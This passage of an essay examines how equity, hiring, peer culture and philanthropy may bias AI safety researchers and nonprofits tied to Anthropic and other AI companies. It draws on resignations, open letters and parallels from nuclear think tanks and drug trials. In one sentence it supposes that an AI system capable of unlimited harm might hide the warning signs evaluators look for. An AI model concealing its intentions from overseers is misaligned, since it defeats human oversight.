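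Access to secret information can also change whom people listen to. In late 1968 Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to become national security adviser, that he would first feel foolish for not having known the information before, and then regard everyone without it as a fool. Ellsberg expected Kissinger to stop learning from such people, because he would always wonder what they would say if they knew what he knew.

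An Anthropic employee made a similar point in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay. The pressures he listed on his judgment included the pleasure of being "in the know", his friends, and his secure, prestigious job. He thought all of these affected him much more than his equity did. He could be wrong, as he admitted, since people don't notice everything that influences them.

### Who applies, stays and gets promoted

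Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, believes that the company selects for altruism. Mikhail Samin, one of its harshest critics, agrees that it attracts altruistic people, but he questions its motives and has described the process as a trick. In a post to Anthropic employees in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he argued that the company attracts people from effective altruism by talking publicly about safety, just as OpenAI once attracted talent by being a nonprofit.

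An altruist can disagree with the company, but altruism and agreement are likely to go together at Anthropic. People who want to do good have little reason to apply if they think Anthropic's success is bad for the world, and they have a reason to leave if they reach that conclusion after joining.

Departures could produce agreement even if the company hired believers and doubters equally. Suppose that half of its staff think it makes the world safer and half doubt it. If 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters leave each year, and the company doesn't replace them, the believers' share after four years will be

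$$\frac{0.95^4}{0.95^4 + 0.80^4} \approx 67\%.$$

Nobody in this example has changed their mind, but an outsider who surveyed the staff in the first and fourth years might conclude that working there had persuaded people.

Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, so departures may have less effect there than hiring does. Low turnover also means the public rarely hears from anyone who knows the company well and no longer depends on it.

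Promotion is harder to study, and there seem to be no public figures on whether AI companies promote people faster if they believe the company's success is good for the world. This could happen without any test of loyalty, because believers will probably work harder. At OpenAI, the merger of the safety and research teams put safety staff under an executive who is also responsible for making models more capable. That executive may treat people who recommend delays fairly, but they now have a reason to wonder whether doing so will hurt their chances of promotion.

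### Zarkesh's letter and Cohn's year

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He researched ways to train models to operate computers, then led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He left in about August 2026. In his letter, published that November, he says he quit partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and was surprised by how much his view changed.

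Zarkesh traces the problem to the belief, which he thinks Anthropic's founders held sincerely, that the world is safer if the people building AI understand its dangers. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead is altruistic, and so is any compromise that keeps it ahead. In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable.

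This reasoning works only if Anthropic's rivals are worse. Zarkesh worries that it gave the company a constant reason to think badly of OpenAI and Altman, because a kinder view would have made Anthropic's speed harder to defend. He thinks individuals were biased too, because people who saw themselves as altruists found it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and their intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared the same biases. He writes that he did not fully appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

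Carol Cohn wrote that learning the strategists' language is "a transformative, rather than an additive, process". She meant that the words newcomers learn change which thoughts come easily to them. Zarkesh also describes a transformation, but he attributes it to people wanting to believe that their work was good, as did everyone around them. This is closer to Paul Musgrave's view that people change because they want to belong.

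Cohn noticed herself changing during her year among the strategists, while Zarkesh says he noticed much of the change in himself only afterward. The most likely reason is that Cohn came to study the group as an opponent, so she could compare her new thoughts with her old ones. Zarkesh joined Anthropic because he already agreed with it, so he had no such contrast to notice. Most safety researchers who join an AI company are more like Zarkesh than Cohn.

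Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's rivalry with its competitors also resembles the missile gap. RAND's analysts assumed the worst about the Soviet Union when the case for more missiles depended on that assumption, and some regarded lower estimates as disloyal. Zarkesh calls Anthropic's views of its competitors "dogmatic", though he does not say that anyone accused him of disloyalty. IT之家 adds that while he worked at Anthropic, he compared its culture to a hive mind but did not see that its distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies.

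The letter is good evidence that a thoughtful employee can misjudge his own reasons, but it is one person's recollection. Zarkesh worked on capabilities and infrastructure, so the letter is weaker evidence about safety researchers, whose job is to look for problems. He had also begun to doubt Anthropic while he worked there, so he could still see some problems from inside its culture. People who quit also have a motive to think badly of the company, because resigning is easier to live with if the company deserved it. And after three months of talking mostly to outsiders, he may have absorbed some of their opinions.

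Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with delaying a major training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These decisions don't fit a simple story of rationalization, because staff who could talk themselves out of every costly decision would not have made them.

### The case for going inside

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that offers career advice, Karnofsky explained why he works at Anthropic. He put much of his hope in measures that reduce risk without making a company fall far behind, such as better protection against model theft and monitors that check an AI system's work for signs of sabotage. Somebody has to make such a measure work in a real product at a tolerable cost. Once one company has done so, its rivals have a working example and fewer excuses not to adopt it.

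This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic winning the race or having unusually virtuous leaders. A modest measure that five companies adopt could easily prevent more harm than a perfect one that only one small company uses. The argument also explains why a researcher might prefer a company to a university, since competitors can more easily dismiss a method that nobody has tried at full scale.

Amodei makes a stronger claim about influence on rivals. In October 2026 he answered Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner who had listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to contradict its stated concern about safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which he wrote that a company's good example is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. He also listed steps that lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including support for SB 53, strict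 filters against biological weapons and a delay in releasing a powerful model.

Calvin's list included Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power and its decision to drop earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei accepted that Anthropic had handled some of these badly and defended others as ordinary business or necessary flexibility. Both lists can be accurate, because a company that has to stay at the frontier to have influence will take costly precautions and also build as fast as it can. The argument depends on how much rivals changed their behavior because of Anthropic, and neither list shows that.

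The last argument is that one careful company would achieve little by stopping. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would want to stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask "what can you accomplish by pausing?" He said that announcing a pause might shock governments into regulating the industry, or it might be ridiculed for a few days while everyone else carried on. He was giving his own opinion, he said, not Anthropic's.

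This is a serious argument. If a careful company drops out, its rivals may feel a little less pressure to hurry, but the company also loses any chance of developing advanced AI first. The argument's weakness is that the people estimating what a pause would accomplish would mostly be the company's own staff and their contacts at other companies, and many of them would lose a great deal of money if they concluded that it would accomplish a lot. A system capable of unlimited harm might also be good at hiding the signs that Karnofsky would be looking for.

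Karnofsky did not get this view from his job. In October 2023, more than a year before he joined Anthropic, he wrote that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but was unsure whether a partial pause would help. He disclosed then that he was married to Anthropic's president, so he already had a stake in the company. Having held the view before he was hired is therefore weaker evidence of independence for him than it would be for most people.

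Karnofsky had joined Anthropic to help write its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. His argument for the change may have persuaded the company, or it may have justified a decision that competition would have forced anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because in either case they would see a reasonable argument and a policy that matches it.

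In his essay, Carlsmith makes the case for joining Anthropic even though he doesn't think that it or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He supports methods of stopping everyone from building it until people understand the problem far better, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself. In his view, someone can believe all this and still do useful work there in the meantime. This position is consistent, but it depends on noticing when the time has come, and a job there can make that harder.

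### The case for staying out

80,000 Hours has continued to recommend some jobs at Anthropic, and critics within effective altruism have objected. They say the company has moved from cautious research toward selling its models to large businesses and the military, and has weakened or abandoned earlier promises. They argue that a safety researcher who joins lends the company credibility and helps it recruit more people, regardless of the quality of the research.

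Zarkesh's letter supports part of this. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He also thinks it has helped Chinese companies, which can train cheaper models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If he is right, the good a researcher does at Anthropic has to outweigh the harm of helping the company move faster. The two can be hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

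A second objection is that safety staff have little say over what the company tells governments. Samin urges Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics. He accuses the company of lobbying against regulation and mostly failing to support California's SB 1047. He also says its lobbyists are less frank about extinction in private than in public, which outsiders can't check. The record is more mixed, since Anthropic gave the amended SB 1047 qualified support and later backed SB 53.

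In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the document, which Anthropic filed before selling its shares, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Lawyers and bankers shape such filings, so the tone may reveal little about anyone's beliefs. But a year earlier, Carlsmith had written that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. A reader of his essay suggested that employees who agreed with him should ask the company's policy team whether it also agreed and whether it planned to tell lawmakers.

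The advice not to join is strongest when the work would mainly make models more capable, or when the company could easily hire someone equally good. In the second case, the researcher would add little to safety by accepting and could probably do more as an independent critic. The advice is weaker for research that only a company's own staff can do. The choice also depends on whether one thinks a careful company can succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think every developer would fail, so for them no amount of good work inside a company would be enough.

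The people who give this advice have commitments too. Many want a halt to AI development and would lose friends and standing if they concluded that Anthropic was doing good, but they do not have millions of dollars at stake.

### Declining equity and other safeguards

Employees can remove the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing equity. Carlsmith considered this after a reader told him that someone who helps to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if it isn't. He agreed that the conflict was real and added that a cash salary could bias him too. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep the question open. His reasons included the good he could do by donating some of the money, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and the possibility of having children.

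He also planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. This is a sensible precaution, because a person who is counting on the money will find it harder to resign. But it works only if he keeps to the plan as he and his colleagues grow richer.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how equity affects the credibility of a warning. Some thought outsiders would trust a safety researcher more if he had plainly given up the money. Another pointed out that a warning may be more convincing from someone who stands to lose money by it, particularly inside the company, where he can tell colleagues that he would lose money too. That reader thought this would work badly in public, because many people believe that talk of extinction is good for business and would not see the warning as a sacrifice.

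Both sides have a point. As with the witnesses in the earlier calculation, a warning is most convincing when it comes from someone who loses by giving it, but the same person's assurance that a model is safe is weak evidence. Since companies release most of the models they test, the public hears many more assurances than warnings. This is a good reason for people who evaluate models to decline equity, even if doing so would make their rare warnings slightly less convincing.

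It would be costly for one person to do this alone. Carlsmith raised the possibility that companies could pay safety staff the same total amount entirely in cash. This would remove their stake in the share price without making safety work pay worse than other research. If safety researchers earned less, more of the good ones might work on making models more capable instead. Staff paid in cash could still fear being fired, but a long notice period or guaranteed severance pay would reduce that fear.

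Employees who promise their shares to charity still want the price to rise if they expect the money to do great good. Selling shares as soon as the lock-up allows would do more to reduce the conflict of interest, although most of an employee's awards may not have vested by then.

None of these measures would affect the biases that colleagues share. As a remedy, Zarkesh urges his former colleagues to talk to people at other companies while they still work at Anthropic. This takes little effort, but employees with secrets to keep can't talk freely about their work, and they may choose outsiders who already agree with them. It might be better for employees to write down, before taking the job, what would make them leave, and to give the list to a friend who disagrees with the company.

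As a governance safeguard, Anthropic intends the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can elect and remove a majority of its directors, to have no financial interest in the company, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and other employees get a special class of shares that can vote on only a few questions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees' lack of a financial stake protects their judgment, but people with very large stakes can still override it.

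## Money from AI companies in outside organizations

A safety researcher at a nonprofit has no Anthropic shares waiting to vest, but the nonprofit's donors may own many. Until about 2020, the field's funding came mainly from fortunes made at other technology companies, such as Skype and Facebook. Anthropic's stock market debut has since enriched thousands of its employees, some of whom have worried about AI for years and want to give money away. If they become the main donors to outside groups that monitor AI companies, those groups will depend on the industry's money.

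### Promises and payments

Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a promise worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same promise at about $37.8 billion. Its value nearly tripled in eight months, although the founders had promised nothing more. Each one-dollar rise in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to that value.

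The pledges are apparently not legally binding, and the founders could take decades to keep them. Employees are also giving, but many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some use donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later. The money may take years to reach a working charity.

Anthropic matches its employees' donations to charity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that early hires could get three dollars from the company for each dollar they gave, and that about half the staff take part in matching. At the three-to-one rate, an employee's gift of $1 million brings a charity $4 million, $3 million of it from Anthropic. A nonprofit that refuses company money but accepts employees' gifts would have to turn down the match as well.

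Anthropic makes the match in a class of shares that, according to its registration statement, has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes. A charity that keeps the shares gains when their price rises, but they give it no say in how the company behaves.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is separate from this personal giving. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the first such rise could take the fund to 7% of $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion, more than double its initial value.

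Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so a grant from it would be company money. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Its main example of a possible use is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company says most of its work on AI safety will stay in-house.

| Money | Who controls it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges, $112 billion at the offering price | The founders | Promised |
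| Employees' gifts and the company match | Employees, with company money added | Partly given, with most shares locked up until spring |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | Anthropic | Announced in October, subject to stockholder approval |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, which had reached $20 million by March | Anthropic, then the recipient | Given |

Much of the personal giving will probably go to causes such as malaria prevention and animal welfare, which have nothing to do with who oversees AI companies. But the field of AI safety is so small that even a small fraction of the money would transform it. If each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety full-time in 2025 costs $200,000 a year, one percent of the founders' pledges would pay for all of them for five years.

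### Coefficient Giving and its Anthropic stake

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is well placed to distribute the new money. Pollard reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism. When it changed its name in November 2025, it set up funds that other donors can join, and it welcomes donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. An Anthropic engineer who has a lot of money to give but no time to choose grants could reasonably leave the choice to its staff.

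This would give Coefficient even more influence over the field. In October 2025 it acknowledged that it already had "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Transformer points out that this will work only if Anthropic's employees make some decisions of their own.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who funded the creation of Coefficient, were also early investors in Anthropic. Their spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The move removed their private interest in the share price, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so anyone who hopes for its grants has a reason to want the company to succeed.

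In September 2026, critics of AI risk advocates made this a public accusation. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argued that allies of the company were backing organizations that warned about AI. Three days earlier, Kevin Bass (2026) had gone further on X, claiming that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, that its grants supported a network of AI safety groups, and that the testing nonprofit METR was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll".

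METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also declined donations to protect its impartiality. If METR follows its own rules, Bass's claim about the payroll is wrong. His weaker claim, that some of METR's donors depend on a foundation with large holdings of Anthropic stock, could still be true. But this would distort a test result only if METR's staff protected Anthropic's share price for the sake of a foundation that supports their donors, which is a much less direct influence than a company has over an evaluator it pays.

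### Who pays for research on nuclear weapons

Think tanks that study nuclear weapons have had this problem for longer. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris asked whether money from people with a stake in nuclear weapons helped explain why experts so rarely questioned deterrence.

They merged the top forty think tanks from each of two lists in a 2017 ranking, one for foreign policy and one for defense. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding and one with an unrelated focus, which left 45. They then searched donor lists and annual reports for two kinds of interested donor: companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons, and governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

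They found that 58% of the think tanks had taken money from such companies, 91% from such governments, and 56% from both. They conclude that all 45 had an interested donor, although these percentages add up to only about 42 of the 45:

$$58\% + 91\% - 56\% = 93\%.$$

The last few may be institutes that belong to a government, which the study counted separately. This difference matters less than the study's broad definition of an interested government, which included every NATO member. A grant from Denmark's foreign ministry therefore counted, though Denmark has no nuclear weapons. The 58% figure is a better comparison for money from AI companies. *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021) describes a second survey, of 12 think tanks, almost all of which had taken money from companies in the nuclear weapons industry in 2020.

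These surveys identify the sources of the money but don't measure its effects. Because nearly every think tank had a donor with a vested interest, Egeland and Pelopidas had no independent group to compare with the rest. They relied instead on interviews with nine current or former think tank employees and four people who had managed grants for donors. They did not choose the thirteen to be representative, and found some through other interviewees.

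Direct censorship seemed rare but did happen. One researcher resigned after a think tank canceled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that closed when its biggest donor, a government, withdrew its money after critical work on deterrence. Self-censorship was more common, and all but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future".

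Egeland and Pelopidas thought a third effect, which they called perspective filtering, was the most important. Donors rarely need to change an analyst's mind, because they can pay people who already agree with them. Those people then write more reports, train more students and appear at more conferences. This is the selection claim from the insider-legitimation critique, applied to a whole field instead of one institution.

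### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine offers much better measurements, because researchers have run thousands of drug trials with different sponsors. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on industry sponsorship for Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical research. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

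Companies have sometimes hidden bad results. *Climate Change, Nuclear Economics, and Conflicts of Interest* (Shrader-Frechette 2009) cites Merck, which suppressed data on harmful effects of its drug Vioxx. But the sponsored studies in the Cochrane review did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A sponsor can get a favorable result without breaking any rules by comparing its drug with a weak rival. Some of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, since companies have reason to fund drugs that already look promising.

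The closest parallel is an AI company that pays an evaluator to test the company's model. The review gives good reason to expect bias in that case, even if the tests look sound. A company engineer's gift to a nonprofit's general budget is a weaker tie, and there are too few comparable AI evaluations to measure its effect. The direction of the bias is also less certain. A drug company wants to hear that its drug is safe, but many of Anthropic's employees believe that AI is dangerous and that their own company is unusually careful. As donors, they might favor groups that warn loudly about AI in general and go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

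### Which groups the money reaches

To see how filtering could work in AI safety, suppose that ten groups test AI models and ten others campaign to halt AI development, each with $2 million a year. New donors then give the testers $100 million a year and the campaigners nothing. The testers' share of the money rises from 50% to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind or suppressed a finding. An outsider who counted reports and conference talks might conclude that experts had lost interest in a halt.

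Transformer thinks that groups running tests, studying alignment or drafting workable rules may attract substantial funding, while PauseAI and MIRI, which want AI development to stop, probably won't get much. Groups lobbying for less regulation are unlikely to benefit either, it adds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". That could be true, but a funder might also refuse because it thinks her campaign won't work.

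Anthropic's own political spending shows which positions the company is willing to support. When it announced its gift to Public First Action, its listed priorities included transparency from AI companies, export controls on chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not a halt to development. The company made the fair point that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

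Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy recommended that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and required that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best able to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

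Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies, while METR does not. In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

Even so, the Center for AI Safety, which received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, has openly criticized Anthropic. On the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, announcing that it had signed the MisAnthropic Statement, a public attack on the company's reputation for safety. The center is unlikely to have chosen that day if past grants or the hope of new ones had bought its loyalty. METR has also remained willing to criticize. Mowshowitz's October roundup of disputes about Anthropic has a section on METR's questions about the methodology of a risk report.

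These cases count against the claim that AI money silences its recipients. They are weaker evidence about filtering, because both groups were well known before Anthropic's employees became so rich, and a prominent group can risk annoying a donor. A new group that wants to criticize Anthropic may never get its first grant, and the public won't know what it would have published. A better test would compare how fast budgets grow, over several years, at groups that want binding limits on AI companies and at groups that don't.

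### Ways to reduce the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A reader who knows that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder can take that into account when reading its coverage of Coefficient. However, disclosures often don't reach the public. Egeland and Pelopidas note that journalists who use a think tank's work seldom mention who funded it, and the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* recommends that news organizations make reporting such conflicts of interest a professional standard. Disclosure also doesn't help groups that received no grant.

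Refusing money from AI companies goes further, but some may still arrive indirectly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, turns down money from frontier companies and their employees but accepts it from foundations, whose own wealth may come partly from AI shares. Foundations could reduce that problem by selling the shares. Donors who sit on a nonprofit's board could recuse themselves from decisions about their own companies. Similarly, Anthropic's employees could let someone else choose which groups that evaluate Anthropic get their money.

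Pooled funds combine money from many donors and let other people choose the grants, so no single donor can punish a critic. But they are poor protection against filtering by viewpoint if the people choosing the grants all think alike. Adding donors doesn't necessarily help either. The OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October, could balance donors whose money comes from Anthropic in a dispute between the two companies. But the foundation and those donors would all lose money if governments halted AI development.

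| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of donors and amounts | Readers' ignorance of a conflict | Donors' power over which groups exist |
| Refusal or recusal | A company's direct hold over its critics and evaluators | Indirect funding and shared beliefs |
| Sale of AI shares by foundations | A funder's stake in the share price | The funder's opinions |
| Pooled funds | One donor's power to punish a group | The preferences of whoever chooses the grants |
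| Public funds | Dependence on AI wealth | Dependence on the government |

Public money would help most with filtering, since a research council can support people whom no rich donor likes. But in the nuclear study, governments were the most common donors with interests at stake, and the American government now wants to stay ahead of China in AI, so a public fund would need some distance from officials pursuing that goal. Long grants that the funder can't easily withdraw would provide some of that distance. One think tank analyst in the nuclear study worked under a similar arrangement and found it reassuring, despite the think tank's close ties to its main funder.

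## Dissent by employees as a test of the critique

If a job at an AI company changes what people believe about AI, employees should talk about its dangers differently from people the companies don't pay. The dependence and socialization claims together make three predictions:

- Employees will voice less alarm than outsiders.
- Most dissenters will speak only after they have left.
- Employees will suggest ways to manage AI development, while calls to stop it come from outside.

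Evidence that fits these predictions may have other explanations. Employees who keep quiet may agree with outsiders but fear for their jobs. Selection could also produce a workforce that never calls for a halt, even if the job changed nobody's mind. The predictions are most informative when they fail, because an employee who raises an alarm with a job and shares at stake is doing what critics say such people won't do.

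### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace of automated AI research deliberately.

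In their open letter, the frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed their request but pointed out that it was about preparing for future coordination. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague".

Signing the 2026 statement probably took little courage. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it, so many employees were agreeing with their own bosses. In 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about AI risk, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. That letter asked the companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism. The number of signatures rose about a hundredfold in two years, but the 2026 signatories criticized no company and blamed competitive pressure instead.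 The increase shows that worrying about AI had become respectable inside the companies, but not that employees had become more willing to criticize their employers.

The letter still counts against the prediction that employees will voice less alarm. Parmy Olson had counted about 373 safety staff at four leading companies that spring, so most of the signatories probably did not work on safety. Seventy-six people added personal comments, and some went much further than the joint text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down to survive.

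### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he urged other employees to rethink their work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he left the industry altogether.

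He lost money by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, which he was also attacking. He therefore resembles the witness in the earlier calculation who loses by raising the alarm. But part of his charge was a forecast. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

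He also said that a sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh made a similar complaint in November. By then Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, so the two accounts may not be independent.

Coxon and Mrinank Sharma both fit the prediction that dissenters speak as they leave. Sharma, a leader of safety research at Anthropic, had resigned earlier in the year. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organization, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*.

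The reaction of Coxon's colleagues fits that prediction badly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that people there did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the two men made these statements.

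However, they agreed with Coxon mainly about the danger. In the posts that Nolan quotes, neither man said that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly or that his colleagues should leave. They may simply have disagreed with Coxon on those points. But someone who did think Anthropic was reckless would probably resign, as Coxon did, so few current employees would hold that opinion. When the dissent is about the employer, the prediction that dissenters speak after leaving is therefore partly true by construction.

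In response to Coxon, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### Whether employees worry less than outsiders

Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Under a simple version of the dependence claim, senior staff should be less concerned, since they usually hold the most shares. But Anthropic drew most of its first employees from the AI safety community, so seniority may mainly reflect when someone joined. Senior staff also see more of the evidence and can better afford to lose their jobs. Marks was giving an impression and published no figures.

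A survey comparing similar researchers inside and outside the companies could settle the question, but none seems to have been published. The closest attempt dates from 2021, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, universities and elsewhere. Forty-four (38%) replied. Their median estimate was about a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems not doing what their makers intended.

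Forty-four answers are too few to compare employers. Suppose that half came from company staff and half from outsiders, and that estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between the two averages would be

$$1.96 \times 25 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{22} + \tfrac{1}{22}} \approx 15 \text{ points}.$$

Company staff could have been ten points less worried than outsiders, and the survey would probably have missed it.

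Later surveys are much larger but cover a different population, which combines researchers at universities and companies. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, contacted 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, about 17%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of AI, Nolan reports. A 2023 follow-up had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, and the median was again 5%. A smaller survey by Severin Field in 2025, of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Familiarity may therefore matter more than the employer, although people who find the subject silly also have little reason to read about it.

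Hubinger's estimate is higher than the typical answer in these surveys, and the gap is wider than it looks because his estimate covers only the next ten years, while the 2022 questions had no deadline. But it is far below that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are nearly certain that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Employees who speak up about AI risk are more alarmed than most AI researchers and less alarmed than the best-known outside advocates, so whether they "worry less than outsiders" depends on which outsiders one means. They also chose to speak, so their posts are weak evidence of what thousands of silent colleagues think.

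Amodei's own answer was milder. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), recounts that Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Soares is an opponent who chose his examples, but one of Amodei's employees had answered nearly the same question that month with a number. If the dependence claim is right, the person with the most at stake should give the mildest answer. But Amodei was also a chief executive two months away from a stock market listing, which gave him a legal reason to be careful.

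A better survey would question people with a job offer from an AI company before they decide whether to accept it, and again two years later. If those who accept become less worried while those who decline do not, the job is the likely cause. If the two groups already disagree at the start, selection explains at least part of the difference.

### Managing AI development or stopping it

The evidence is strongest for the prediction that employees will want to manage AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His statement applied to his own employer, but it concerned the speed of development, and OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August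 28. Sam Altman had already spoken of a "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a shared view among the companies that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no company can risk slowing down alone.

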